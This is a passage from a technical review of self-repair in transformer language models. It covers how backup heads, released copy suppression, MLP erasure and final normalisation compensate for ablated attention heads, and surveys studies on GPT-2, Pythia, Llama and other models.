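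Figures from small models may not carry over to large ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* covers models of up to 12 billion parameters and reports that the larger Pythia models compensated for less of a comparable loss than the smaller ones did, but only on the name task.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what each layer adds to the residual stream in ordinary runs, with nothing removed. It compares the directions of these additions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. The similarity between one layer's addition and the next layer's averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose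 each other in this way.

The opposition also depends on the strength of the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues changed that strength, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer should therefore also weaken the opposition to it, which would offset some of the loss. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include the early layers, where direct effects are not very informative.

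Opposition between neighbouring layers is not a measurement of self-repair. Two vectors can point in partly opposite directions without affecting the answer's logit, and the researchers did not measure how much of a removed head's contribution the next layer restores. The opposition is also missing from GPT-2 and Phi. Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2, so this opposition cannot be its only source.

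## By what mechanisms do later parts of the model compensate?

Researchers have found four ways in which later parts of a model make up for a missing head. In backup attention, a later head copies the answer that the missing head would have copied. In released copy suppression, a later head that had been lowering the answer's logit lowers it less. In released erasure, neurons in a later MLP layer that had been lowering the logit also lower it less. The final normalisation can also scale up whatever is left in the residual stream. One head takes over another's role only in backup attention. But all four mechanisms raise the answer's logit after an ablation, so we can't tell from the total amount of self-repair which of them caused it.

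### Backup attention

Backup heads such as 10.6 in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to, and they attend more to the correct name when the name mover heads are removed. McDougall and colleagues searched the model's weights for the link between the two groups of heads.

They calculated what a name mover would write if it attended to a single name, and used the result as the query of a later head. They then ranked the 141 names in GPT-2 small's vocabulary by how well each one matched that query. If the copied name comes near the top, the name mover's output draws the later head towards that name. If it comes near the bottom, the output turns the later head away. Backup heads and negative name movers (the two heads that lower the score of the right name) gave opposite results:

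| | Response when a name mover copies a name | Effect of attending to a name |
|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | attend to it less | raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | attend to it more | lower its logit |

Removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend more to the correct name and raise its logit further. It also makes the negative name movers attend less to that name, so they lower its logit less.

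The weights show how a later head would respond to a name mover's output alone. In a real run, the query also depends on everything else in the residual stream, so McDougall and colleagues tested which part of the output the backup heads respond to. Most backup heads hardly changed when the researchers removed the part that points along the name's vector in the final matrix, which raises the name's logit. The researchers removed this part from the outputs of the name movers and head 10.7, passed the edited outputs only to the queries of later heads, and froze the normalisation. If the backup heads had been responding to this part, removing it should have had much the same effect on them as removing the name movers.

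In another experiment, McDougall and colleagues added extra copies of head 9.9's output to the queries of later heads. The negative name movers attended more to the correct name, even when the researchers added only the part of the output along that name's vector. Adding that part alone did not produce the expected drop in the backup heads' attention to the name. The backup heads must therefore be reading something else that the name movers write, which the researchers did not identify.

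Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Giving them this input amounts to removing every head and MLP between the two groups, so the experiment does not isolate the missing signal.

### Released copy suppression

Head 10.7, the stronger example of a negative head in GPT-2 small, suppresses predictions that repeat an earlier word. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

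McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to check the last two steps. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which logits the head would lower if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head would lower most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy just because they have appeared before.

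Researchers tested which tokens the head attends to by using the output vector of a predicted token as the query and comparing it with every token as a key. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the same token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. To check this, they repeated the test with an ordinary input token as the query, and the match was clearly weaker.

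They then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything the head does except lowering the scores of tokens it attends to, and kept that effect only for tokens among the 5% in the context that the model was predicting most strongly. On ordinary web text, this changed the model's output probabilities 23.1% as much as removing the head's direct effect altogether, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9% of what the head does.

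That percentage depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in the model's prediction error instead, copy suppression explained only 45%. The filter is also fairly loose, since many other late heads kept more than half of their effect under at least part of the same procedure. In a stricter test, they computed the head's attention using only the part of the residual stream along each token's output vector. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after they included related word forms and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression is probably still the head's main function, but its attention depends on more than the prediction of a token.

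The head therefore contributes to self-repair because it has less to suppress without the name movers. McDougall and colleagues confirmed the connection by replacing only the input that the two negative name movers receive from the name movers, using activations from sentences with unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a gap in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Equal attention lowers both names' logits by similar amounts, so most of the effect on the logit difference cancels out.

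To calculate how much of the self-repair this explains, they took the change in each later component's direct effect on the logit difference and divided it by the sum of the changes:

share of component c = (after − before for c) / Σ (after − before for all later components)

By this measure, the two negative name movers together account for 39% of the self-repair.

Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 comes after 10.7 and responds to the same predictions. It suppresses a token less when 10.7 has already lowered that token's score, so removing 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. In this case a later head does take over an earlier one's work of lowering a score. McDougall and colleagues estimate that up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the model's prediction error passes through 11.10.

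Copy suppression also occurs outside the name task and in models other than GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia models. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher et al. studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. They found that the heads favouring the fact suppressed copying in general rather than false statements in particular, so strengthening these heads could also suppress a correct fact.

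Suppressing heads develop after copying heads, which suggests that they correct an earlier tendency to copy. In a model with 160 million parameters, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that copying heads were reliably harmful from training step 1,800, while suppressing heads were reliably helpful only from step 6,000. But the researchers chose the suppressing heads for what they did late in training, so a weak effect early on is partly to be expected.

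### Released erasure in the MLP layers

MLP layers can also cancel part of what an earlier component wrote. Suppose an early head adds x to the answer's logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7x in response, so the logit rises by only 0.3x overall. If a researcher removes the head, the MLP layer has nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by 0.3x, although the head's direct effect was x. By the usual formula, self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

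Rushing and Nanda, who give this example, count it as erasure only if the later part responds to the earlier one. If a third component caused both the +x and the −0.7x, removing the head would leave the −0.7x in place, so nothing would offset the loss.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why an ablation cannot distinguish erasure from a real replacement. The output y is the sum of an early signal x, normally equal to u, and a later response f:

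y = x + f

With complete erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. With complete replacement, f is 0 when x is present and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though x never affected the output under erasure and supplied all of it under replacement before the researcher removed it.

The small effect of an ablation therefore means different things in the two cases. If erasure is the only response, the total effect of 0.3x accurately measures what the head added to the final answer, and the direct effect of x overstates it. If a backup head compensates, the total effect understates what the head contributed in the intact model.

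McGrath and colleagues found erasure by comparing whole MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda then looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. For each token, they identified the neuron that compensated most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The layer as a whole mostly had a strongly positive direct effect, so measuring only its total would not have revealed these neurons.

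A few neurons can account for a lot of the compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda removed head 30.8, they found that for more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. However, they examined only the tokens on which the head contributed most, and they picked the best neuron separately for each token, which favours large values.

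The rest of the layer also changes. In four models, an estimated 60% of the neurons hardly changed, while the other 40% made small changes that largely cancelled out. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the layer's total. Not every compensating neuron is an erasure neuron. In Llama-7B, only the top compensating neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation.

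The neurons also differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each selected token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of tokens. Within a single prompt, the same neurons often recurred. One possible reason is that different neurons suppress different groups of related words. Researchers therefore can't rely on a fixed list of neurons for each head to block this form of compensation.

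### A change of scale

The final normalisation can partly compensate for the loss of a head even if no other component changes its output. It divides the residual stream vector by a scale σ that is proportional to the vector's length. If removing a head shortens the vector, σ gets smaller, so everything still in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where no later head or MLP can respond. Let r be the final residual stream, w the answer's vector in the final matrix, and Δh the change in the head's output. The logit is (w · r) / σ before the ablation and (w · (r + Δh)) / σ′ after it. Subtracting the first from the second gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

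Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

The first term is the gain from scaling up the original logit. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, scaled by the same ratio.

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale produces self-repair of 0.29, more than half of the head's direct effect.

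The gain depends on the size of the whole logit and the loss on the head's direct effect, so at the same ratio, removing a head with a direct effect below about 0.29 would raise the answer's logit. However, a head that small might change the scale by less than 2%. Rescaling is one way a model can appear to do better without a head that was helping it.

The same ratio applies to every logit, so this term does not change which token the model ranks first. It has less effect on the difference between two logits than on a single logit. With a ratio of 1.02, it adds 0.2 to a difference of 10, but only about 0.07 to the average difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on the name task. Studies that track the logit of one correct token will therefore find more repair from normalisation than studies that compare two plausible answers.

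Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream vector because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 90.7% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.8% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation.

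Zero ablation tends to exaggerate the effect because it puts nothing in place of the head's output. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. Only the normalisation could have caused this. The size of the exaggeration varies, and for one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts. Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing the normalisation during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

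They also estimated how much of a head's direct effect normalisation restores overall. For each head, they again took the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effect. On each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect and clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

This figure is only a rough guide. It is a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of all self-repair. Because of the limits, an average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores more than the entire loss on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they studied true-or-false judgements and measured a difference between two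 sets of answers, which a change of scale affects less.

### Measuring the mechanisms together

The November 2026 study *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measures several of these mechanisms in one experiment. To learn how much damage a model can absorb from compression, the researchers removed heads from models of different sizes and tracked where the compensation came from. They used the name task and focused on the heads that find the relevant name in the text, which they call retrieval heads. They ranked these heads by direct effect on the logit difference and removed them in that order with zero ablation.

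Their accounting starts from the direct effect removed, D, and subtracts whatever the rest of the model restores:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the logit difference between the two names. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the change due to the final normalisation. The study's term for B is the backup response, but B is broader than backup attention because it includes any erasure that MLP layers stop performing, as well as changes that make the loss worse.

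In GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the top ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the backup response, 0.32 from released suppression and 0.14 from normalisation. The suppressing heads had been lowering the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so they had little more to release. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits and slightly worsened the loss after about 140 heads.

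Pythia-410M showed the same limit. As the researchers removed its first ten retrieval heads one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression shrank, until almost no suppression remained at the tenth head. Reducing suppression can restore only as much as the suppressing heads were taking away, unless those heads start to favour the answer.

The researchers also tested what triggers each response. They compared a full ablation with a path cut, which removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it available to the rest of the model. The suppressing heads lowered the answer less after the path cut, so losing that direct input was enough to trigger their response. The backup heads' contribution, however, rose after a full ablation but stayed about the same or fell slightly after the path cut.

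Losing the retrieval heads' direct input is therefore not enough to activate these backup heads. Presumably they respond to changes in other heads or MLPs that also read the retrieval heads' output. This seems to conflict with the weights of GPT-2 small, where a name mover's output directly reduces backup heads' attention to the name it copies. The two models may work differently. At the last token position in GPT-2 small, only one MLP layer lies between the name movers in layer 9 and the backup heads in layer 10, so there are few indirect routes. Cutting the direct path from the name movers to those backup heads would help settle the question.

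To compare models of different sizes, the researchers adjusted the ablations so that each Pythia model lost about 0.8 logits of direct effect. They then measured the responses on 2,000 new prompts. All values are in logits, and a negative value in the last column means that the logit difference rose:

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Fall in logit difference |
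|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss and slightly more, while the two largest made up for about a third of it. Most of the drop occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so it looks more like a step than a steady decline. The mechanism also differs between models that recover equally well. In the 410M model, most of the compensation came from released suppression, while in the 1B and 1.4B models almost all of it came from other heads.

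Part of the reason is that the larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, the two suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, or 25% of its final value, compared with 0.2, or 5%, in the 12B model. The researchers hypothesise that small models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct themselves. When they read off the prediction after each layer, the logit difference in the four smaller models rose above its final value before coming down, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. But this early peak disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name.

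They counted only two suppressing heads in each model, but a larger model might divide the same suppression among more heads. If those extra heads suppressed less after the ablation, the effect would appear under "Other heads", which is also small in the larger models. So counting only two heads could distort the split between the columns, but not the overall loss of repair.

The larger models still have backup heads. The researchers selected the heads that accounted for 90% of the positive response (34 heads in the 12B model and only one in the 1B model) and froze them at their original outputs. In the 12B model, this lowered the logit difference by a further 0.30, even though the net response of its other heads had been only 0.07. Some heads may have reduced support for the answer while others increased it, but the researchers did not test this.

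Freezing that one head in the 1B model lowered the logit difference by only 0.10, although the net response of the other heads had been 1.11. When the researchers also froze the two suppressing heads, the logit difference was 0.82 below its original value, about the full direct effect removed. Presumably the suppressing heads suppressed the name less once the backup head could no longer restore it. They had not reduced their suppression in the ordinary ablation because the backup head had already restored the name. One mechanism can thus substitute for another, and the share of the compensation attributed to each depends on which others are free to respond.

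The researchers repeated the comparison using compression, which leaves the retrieval heads working but less accurate. They used a deliberately poor method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better rounding method and less damage, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

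Removing half of all the heads in a model, with only the suppressing heads exempt, gave less clear results. When the removed half included many of the top retrieval heads, repair was positive at every model size but smaller in larger models. When the heads were chosen at random, repair was close to zero on average and had no steady trend with size. Removing half the heads also takes out many that might have compensated, so this is a harsher test than removing retrieval heads alone.

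## Is self-repair a reaction to damage, and why would training produce it?

An ablation does not change the model's weights. Later heads and neurons apply the same calculation as before to a different input, although the word "self-repair" suggests that the model detects damage and responds to it. A later part may already have been opposing the earlier one in the intact model, or it may have begun to act only once the earlier part's signal was gone. A single ablation can't distinguish these cases, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in steps.

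### Ablation as a dose

They used pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, so that one is true and the other false, and had the model judge each one. Consider a neuron that takes different values on the two statements. Let a be its normal value on the statement being judged, m the midpoint between its two normal values, and v the value the researcher gives it. Then:

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

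A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer. A dose of −1 gives it the value it would take on the other statement, which reverses its signal.

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Measured from the midpoint of 2, its signal is +1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, which makes the signal −2 in both cases. That is a dose of −2 on the true statement, where the signal reverses and doubles in size, and a dose of +2 on the false statement, where the signal the researcher meant to remove doubles.

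With the other methods, too, the dose depends on the data, and the researcher usually doesn't know what it was. Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference texts contain equal numbers of true and false statements. On a single pair, the dose can be far from 0, because a − m is tiny when the neuron's two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation with other statements from the same task gives a dose of either +1, which changes nothing, or −1, with roughly equal probability.

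The scale suits neurons because a neuron's activity is a single number, so every possible value falls somewhere on the scale. A head's output is a vector, and zero may not lie on the line through its two normal values. Removing a head by setting its output to zero can therefore take away information that the dose does not measure.

### From opposing the answer to supporting it

In each of the four models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), one or two "core" neurons accounted for much of the judgement, and reversing their signal removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers then used the weights alone to select other units to study, looking for those whose outputs raised or lowered the scores of words like "true", "wrong" and "lie". Most were MLP neurons, and the rest were mainly small parts of attention heads.

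To measure a unit's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its value with its value on the other statement, where the core received the same dose, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. A positive contribution means that the unit increased this preference, and a negative one means that the unit reduced it. Unlike the direct effects in earlier studies, this measure includes the unit's effects through later parts of the model.

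Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core favours neither answer, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the unit's contribution depends on the core. The researchers call a unit a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

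One neuron in Qwen2.5 has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. According to the line, it contributes −2.95 in the unaltered model, −1.79 when the core is neutral and −0.63 when the core's signal is reversed. The neuron opposes the right answer throughout this range, but an ablation study would record the weakening of its opposition as self-repair.

Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 are unresolved, as seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for these models in general, because the researchers selected units with recognisable true-or-false vocabulary.

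Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is a coupling already present in the intact model, which ablation exposes. However, the coupling to the core explains only part of what the compensating units normally do. In the 47 units where they could estimate it, the core accounted for a median of 39% of the unit's ordinary contribution.

### Could the units still be switching on?

If a unit switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat until enough of the signal is gone and then rise, whereas a unit with a constant coupling should change steadily from the start. To check this, the researchers fitted a line to each unit's contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and only then measured its contributions at +½ and −½. The lines' predictions were off by a median of 9% of each unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

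This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit that really did switch on could pass the test about as well as a typical unit in the study. For example, a unit's contribution might stay at zero until the dose reaches 0, then rise steadily to 1.2 at −1. The line fitted to its three original points would miss the value at each half dose by 0.1, or about 8% of the range, and would explain 89% of the variance.

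The researchers note that the measurements at half doses don't support a straight line over other smooth curves. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements much better. They also report that adding a quadratic term barely changed γ, but that was almost guaranteed because the doses are symmetric around zero, so a quadratic term has little effect on the slope.

The best individual cases are more convincing. For the units featured from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the largest error at a half dose was between 1.4% and 2.4% of the range. A switch at the midpoint would have produced a much larger error. But the researchers chose these units from among the best fits, so many others could still switch gradually.

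They also tried to predict the couplings from the weights. For each unit, they measured how well the vector that the core writes aligns with the vectors the unit uses to read the residual stream, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The units' ranking by alignment agreed fairly well with their ranking by the size of γ, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 in each model. But alignment does not predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the unit's ordinary contribution about as strongly as with γ.

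This supports the idea that the response comes from the trained network rather than the experimental method. It doesn't rule out a switch, because a unit that turned on when the core's signal disappeared would also need that signal as input, and the connection would be just as visible in the weights.

The linear law also holds only over a limited range of doses. Beyond −1 the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 coupled units stayed on their lines. Many ordinary ablations give doses outside this range, so the law can't predict how much compensation they will produce, even if the same coupling causes it.

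### A dormant backup can follow the same law

Even a perfect straight line would not show that a later part visibly opposed the core in the intact model. The two terms in the formula can cancel. The first two rows below follow the law with the same γ of −0.6, and the third is the imaginary switch:

| | Own | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant opponent | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
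| Dormant backup | +0.6 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Switch | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |

The dormant backup contributes nothing in the unaltered model because the core's influence cancels the +0.6 that the backup would otherwise add. When the core's signal disappears, the backup adds that 0.6. This counts as a replacement if the question is what now produces the answer, even though the coupling was there all along. The constant opponent's contribution also changes by 0.6, but only because it stops opposing the answer.

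Such units exist, although the effect in the measured example is tiny. One direction in the output of a Llama 3 attention head has an own value of +0.002 and a γ of −0.002, so its contribution rises from about zero to 0.004 when the signal is reversed.

The study shows that many later units respond to the core in a graded way, and that many already oppose the right answer before any intervention. It doesn't settle whether backups are real. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a unit that is almost uncoupled from the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

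### Testing the law on the name-copying heads

Most of the evidence comes from one task and from units smaller than a head. As a check, the researchers also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. They changed the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by controlled amounts and measured the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that belong to the published circuit or had appeared in earlier work on it.

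Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope (γ = −0.89). The next steepest was backup head 11.2 (γ = −0.13). The third name mover, 10.0, was also a counterweight, so a primary head can compensate for other primary heads.

One of the three exceptions, head 11.10, supports the general account. Its response was curved, apparently because the name movers affect it largely through head 10.7. When the researchers set the outputs of both the name movers and 10.7, the curve became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

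The other exceptions are harder to explain. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are two of the three heads that most resemble name movers and could respond to losing them, yet both had slopes indistinguishable from zero, even though Gong and colleagues had seen 10.6's contribution triple.

One possible reason is that these heads respond partly to whether a name has been copied, not only to which name it was. Exchanging the names preserves the signal that a name mover has copied something, while zero ablation removes it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the weights that McDougall and colleagues examined turn backup heads' attention away from the particular name being copied.

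The result also depends on the measurement procedure. With the one Ahmad and colleagues used for the larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes, though the lines predicted the half doses less well.

### Why normalisation matters less in this study

Ahmad and colleagues put a limit of 4.5% on the role of normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda estimated 30%. The two figures are compatible, partly because deleting a signal and reversing it have different effects on the length of the residual stream.

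If h is the final residual stream and an intervention adds a vector d to it, the new squared length is:

|h + d|² = |h|² + 2(h · d) + |d|²

Suppose the stream has length 10 and the core writes a vector w of length 2 on one statement and −w on the other, with h · w = 5. Deleting w changes the squared length from 100 to 100 − 10 + 4 = 94. Reversing it gives 100 − 20 + 16 = 96. A dose of −3 gives 100 − 40 + 64 = 124, so the stream is longer than before and normalisation scales everything down. The stream also got longer in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 at large negative doses on true statements.

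The percentages also refer to different things. The 4.5% is a share of the change in a later unit's own contribution, not of the removed head's direct effect, and it comes from checking one unit in each of three models. Those three units went from opposing the right answer to supporting it. A change of scale cannot cause that, because multiplying a negative contribution by a positive number leaves it negative.

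### Dropout, deliberate and accidental

If the couplings exist in the intact model, training must have produced them, although nobody trained these models to survive ablation. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which zeroes a random selection of internal values at each training step. Dropout resembles a mild ablation and discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one value.

Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, however. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout.

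Dropout might still make compensation stronger. Copy suppression is weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2 small, but the models differ in more than dropout. For example, Pythia uses separate matrices to embed and to score tokens. A fair test would be to train the same model twice, with and without dropout, and compare the self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues find the Hydra effect puzzling because it protects against damage that never occurs when a model is in use, so it seems to waste parameters. They suggest that the benefit may come during training. If gradient descent, which adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, the model undergoes a kind of "natural dropout", and a second component that can do the same work would help. They stress that this is conjecture.

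Gradient descent reduces the error on the current batch of text and does not prepare the model for future damage, but it could still produce a backup head. If an update weakened one head, later updates would strengthen any other head that could perform the same function, and both might keep that function after the first recovered. If so, training with larger or noisier updates should produce more compensation, which researchers could test.

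### Correcting overconfidence

Compensation may instead be a side effect of something that helps on ordinary text. In training, a language model's loss is high when it is confident and wrong, but falls little when it becomes more confident in a correct answer. Raising the probability of a correct token from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01. If a different token is correct and its probability falls from 2% to 1% as a result, the loss rises by 0.69. Components that weaken strong predictions can therefore reduce the loss overall. When an ablation makes a prediction less strong, these components weaken it less, which shows up as compensation.

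McDougall and colleagues found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. They measured how each head's direct effect changed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Most heads made the model more overconfident, but head 10.7 and two other suppressing heads stood out for reducing overconfidence. The benefit is an average over many texts, and head 10.7 worsened the prediction almost as often as it improved it.

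The researchers warn that the head may have formed for a reason other than better calibration. It may have developed to correct crude copying of earlier words, or to stop the model from predicting the current token again, which is a particular risk when one matrix both embeds and scores tokens. Pythia uses separate matrices, so that risk can't explain its suppressing heads. The copying explanation fits the later finding in *Copying Before Suppression* that suppressing heads become useful only after copying heads have started to do harm.

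Calibration plausibly explains why the model has heads and neurons that lower the answer's score, but it explains much less about backup heads like 10.6, which raise it.

### Does each layer correct a running guess?

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It treats the residual stream as a running guess at the next token and each layer as an attempt to reduce the remaining error. Part of the motivation is that a model's prediction usually builds up over many layers and is often fairly accurate before the last one.

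Suppose several heads can copy a name. An early component writes a signal that a name is needed, and the first head able to respond copies the name and writes a second signal that the name has been copied. Later heads read the second signal and contribute little. If a researcher removes the head that copied the name, the first signal is still in the residual stream but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name. A backup head would then be an ordinary head that usually contributes little because an earlier head has already copied the name.

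Backup heads would be useful even without ablation, because on some texts the first head might miss the name or copy it only weakly, and a later head could make up the difference. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads of GPT-2 small copy names on more general text, so the division into name movers and backups may partly reflect the original task's narrow set of sentences.

To look for "done" signals, they recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream just before the same head, and ran the model again. If the output signals to later heads that a task is done, the head that produced it might also do less when it receives that signal. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, adding three times its own output reduced its direct effect, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing.

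This fits the hypothesis, but normalisation is another possible explanation. The added vector changes the length of the stream, and because the head reads the stream after normalisation, everything else in its input may become weaker. Adding an unrelated vector of the same length would help to separate this effect from a real signal. Some heads also did the opposite and contributed more after receiving their own output, while others showed a mixture of the two, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

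Rushing and Nanda list further evidence against iterative inference. Previous-token and induction heads show little sign of repair, and many circuits depend on steps happening in a fixed order. In the name task, a later layer can't easily redo the whole sequence that rules out the repeated name. Iterative inference is most plausible for simple jobs near the end of the calculation, such as copying a word into the answer, which is what the clearest examples of backup heads do.

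The hypothesis is compatible with constant couplings, because a head that does less in proportion to how much of the job is already done is a counterweight. But if the "done" signal is the same whichever name was copied, exchanging the two names would not change it, and the dose experiment would not detect the response.

### Damage in ordinary use

People give models texts with missing words, typos and irrelevant sentences. These can deprive an intact head of the information it usually works with. If models compensate for such gaps, the ability would help in normal use, where no one removes heads.

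To study how models recover from damaged inputs, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers without MLP layers on only undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced some of the numbers and tested whether the models still predicted the right next one. The larger model, with ten layers, was right half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong. After further training on sequences with half the numbers replaced by zeros, it reached the same accuracy with 90% wrong, and its performance on undamaged sequences hardly changed.

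The researchers traced the recovery by copying internal values from the undamaged run into the damaged one. In the first layer, copying had about 20 times as much effect at a damaged position as at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at the undamaged positions, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The shift from damaged to undamaged positions also appeared in pretrained models answering questions with misspelled or replaced words. The full study covered five such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

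They also disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the ten-layer model while it processed damaged sequences. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to normal, so recovery did not seem to depend on the heads of any one layer, though the average could hide a layer that mattered a great deal. Disabling the heads was also gentler than removing them, because each disabled head still copied information, with its attention spread evenly over the current and earlier positions.

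Garg and Beck describe their subject as related to but distinct from self-repair, and the link is uncertain. A damaged sequence often still contains enough information to find the answer. In the sequence 2, 0, 6, 8, 10, the last three numbers are enough to predict 12, so a model can recover by relying on them, without any head taking over from another. They did not measure whether particular later heads contributed more on damaged inputs. A direct test of the connection would measure this, then freeze those heads at their normal outputs to see whether the recovery fails.

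The number-sequence models also don't establish that recovery develops without exposure to internal damage, because the researchers trained them with 10% dropout. This left the inputs intact but disrupted some internal values during training.

### When compensation appears in training

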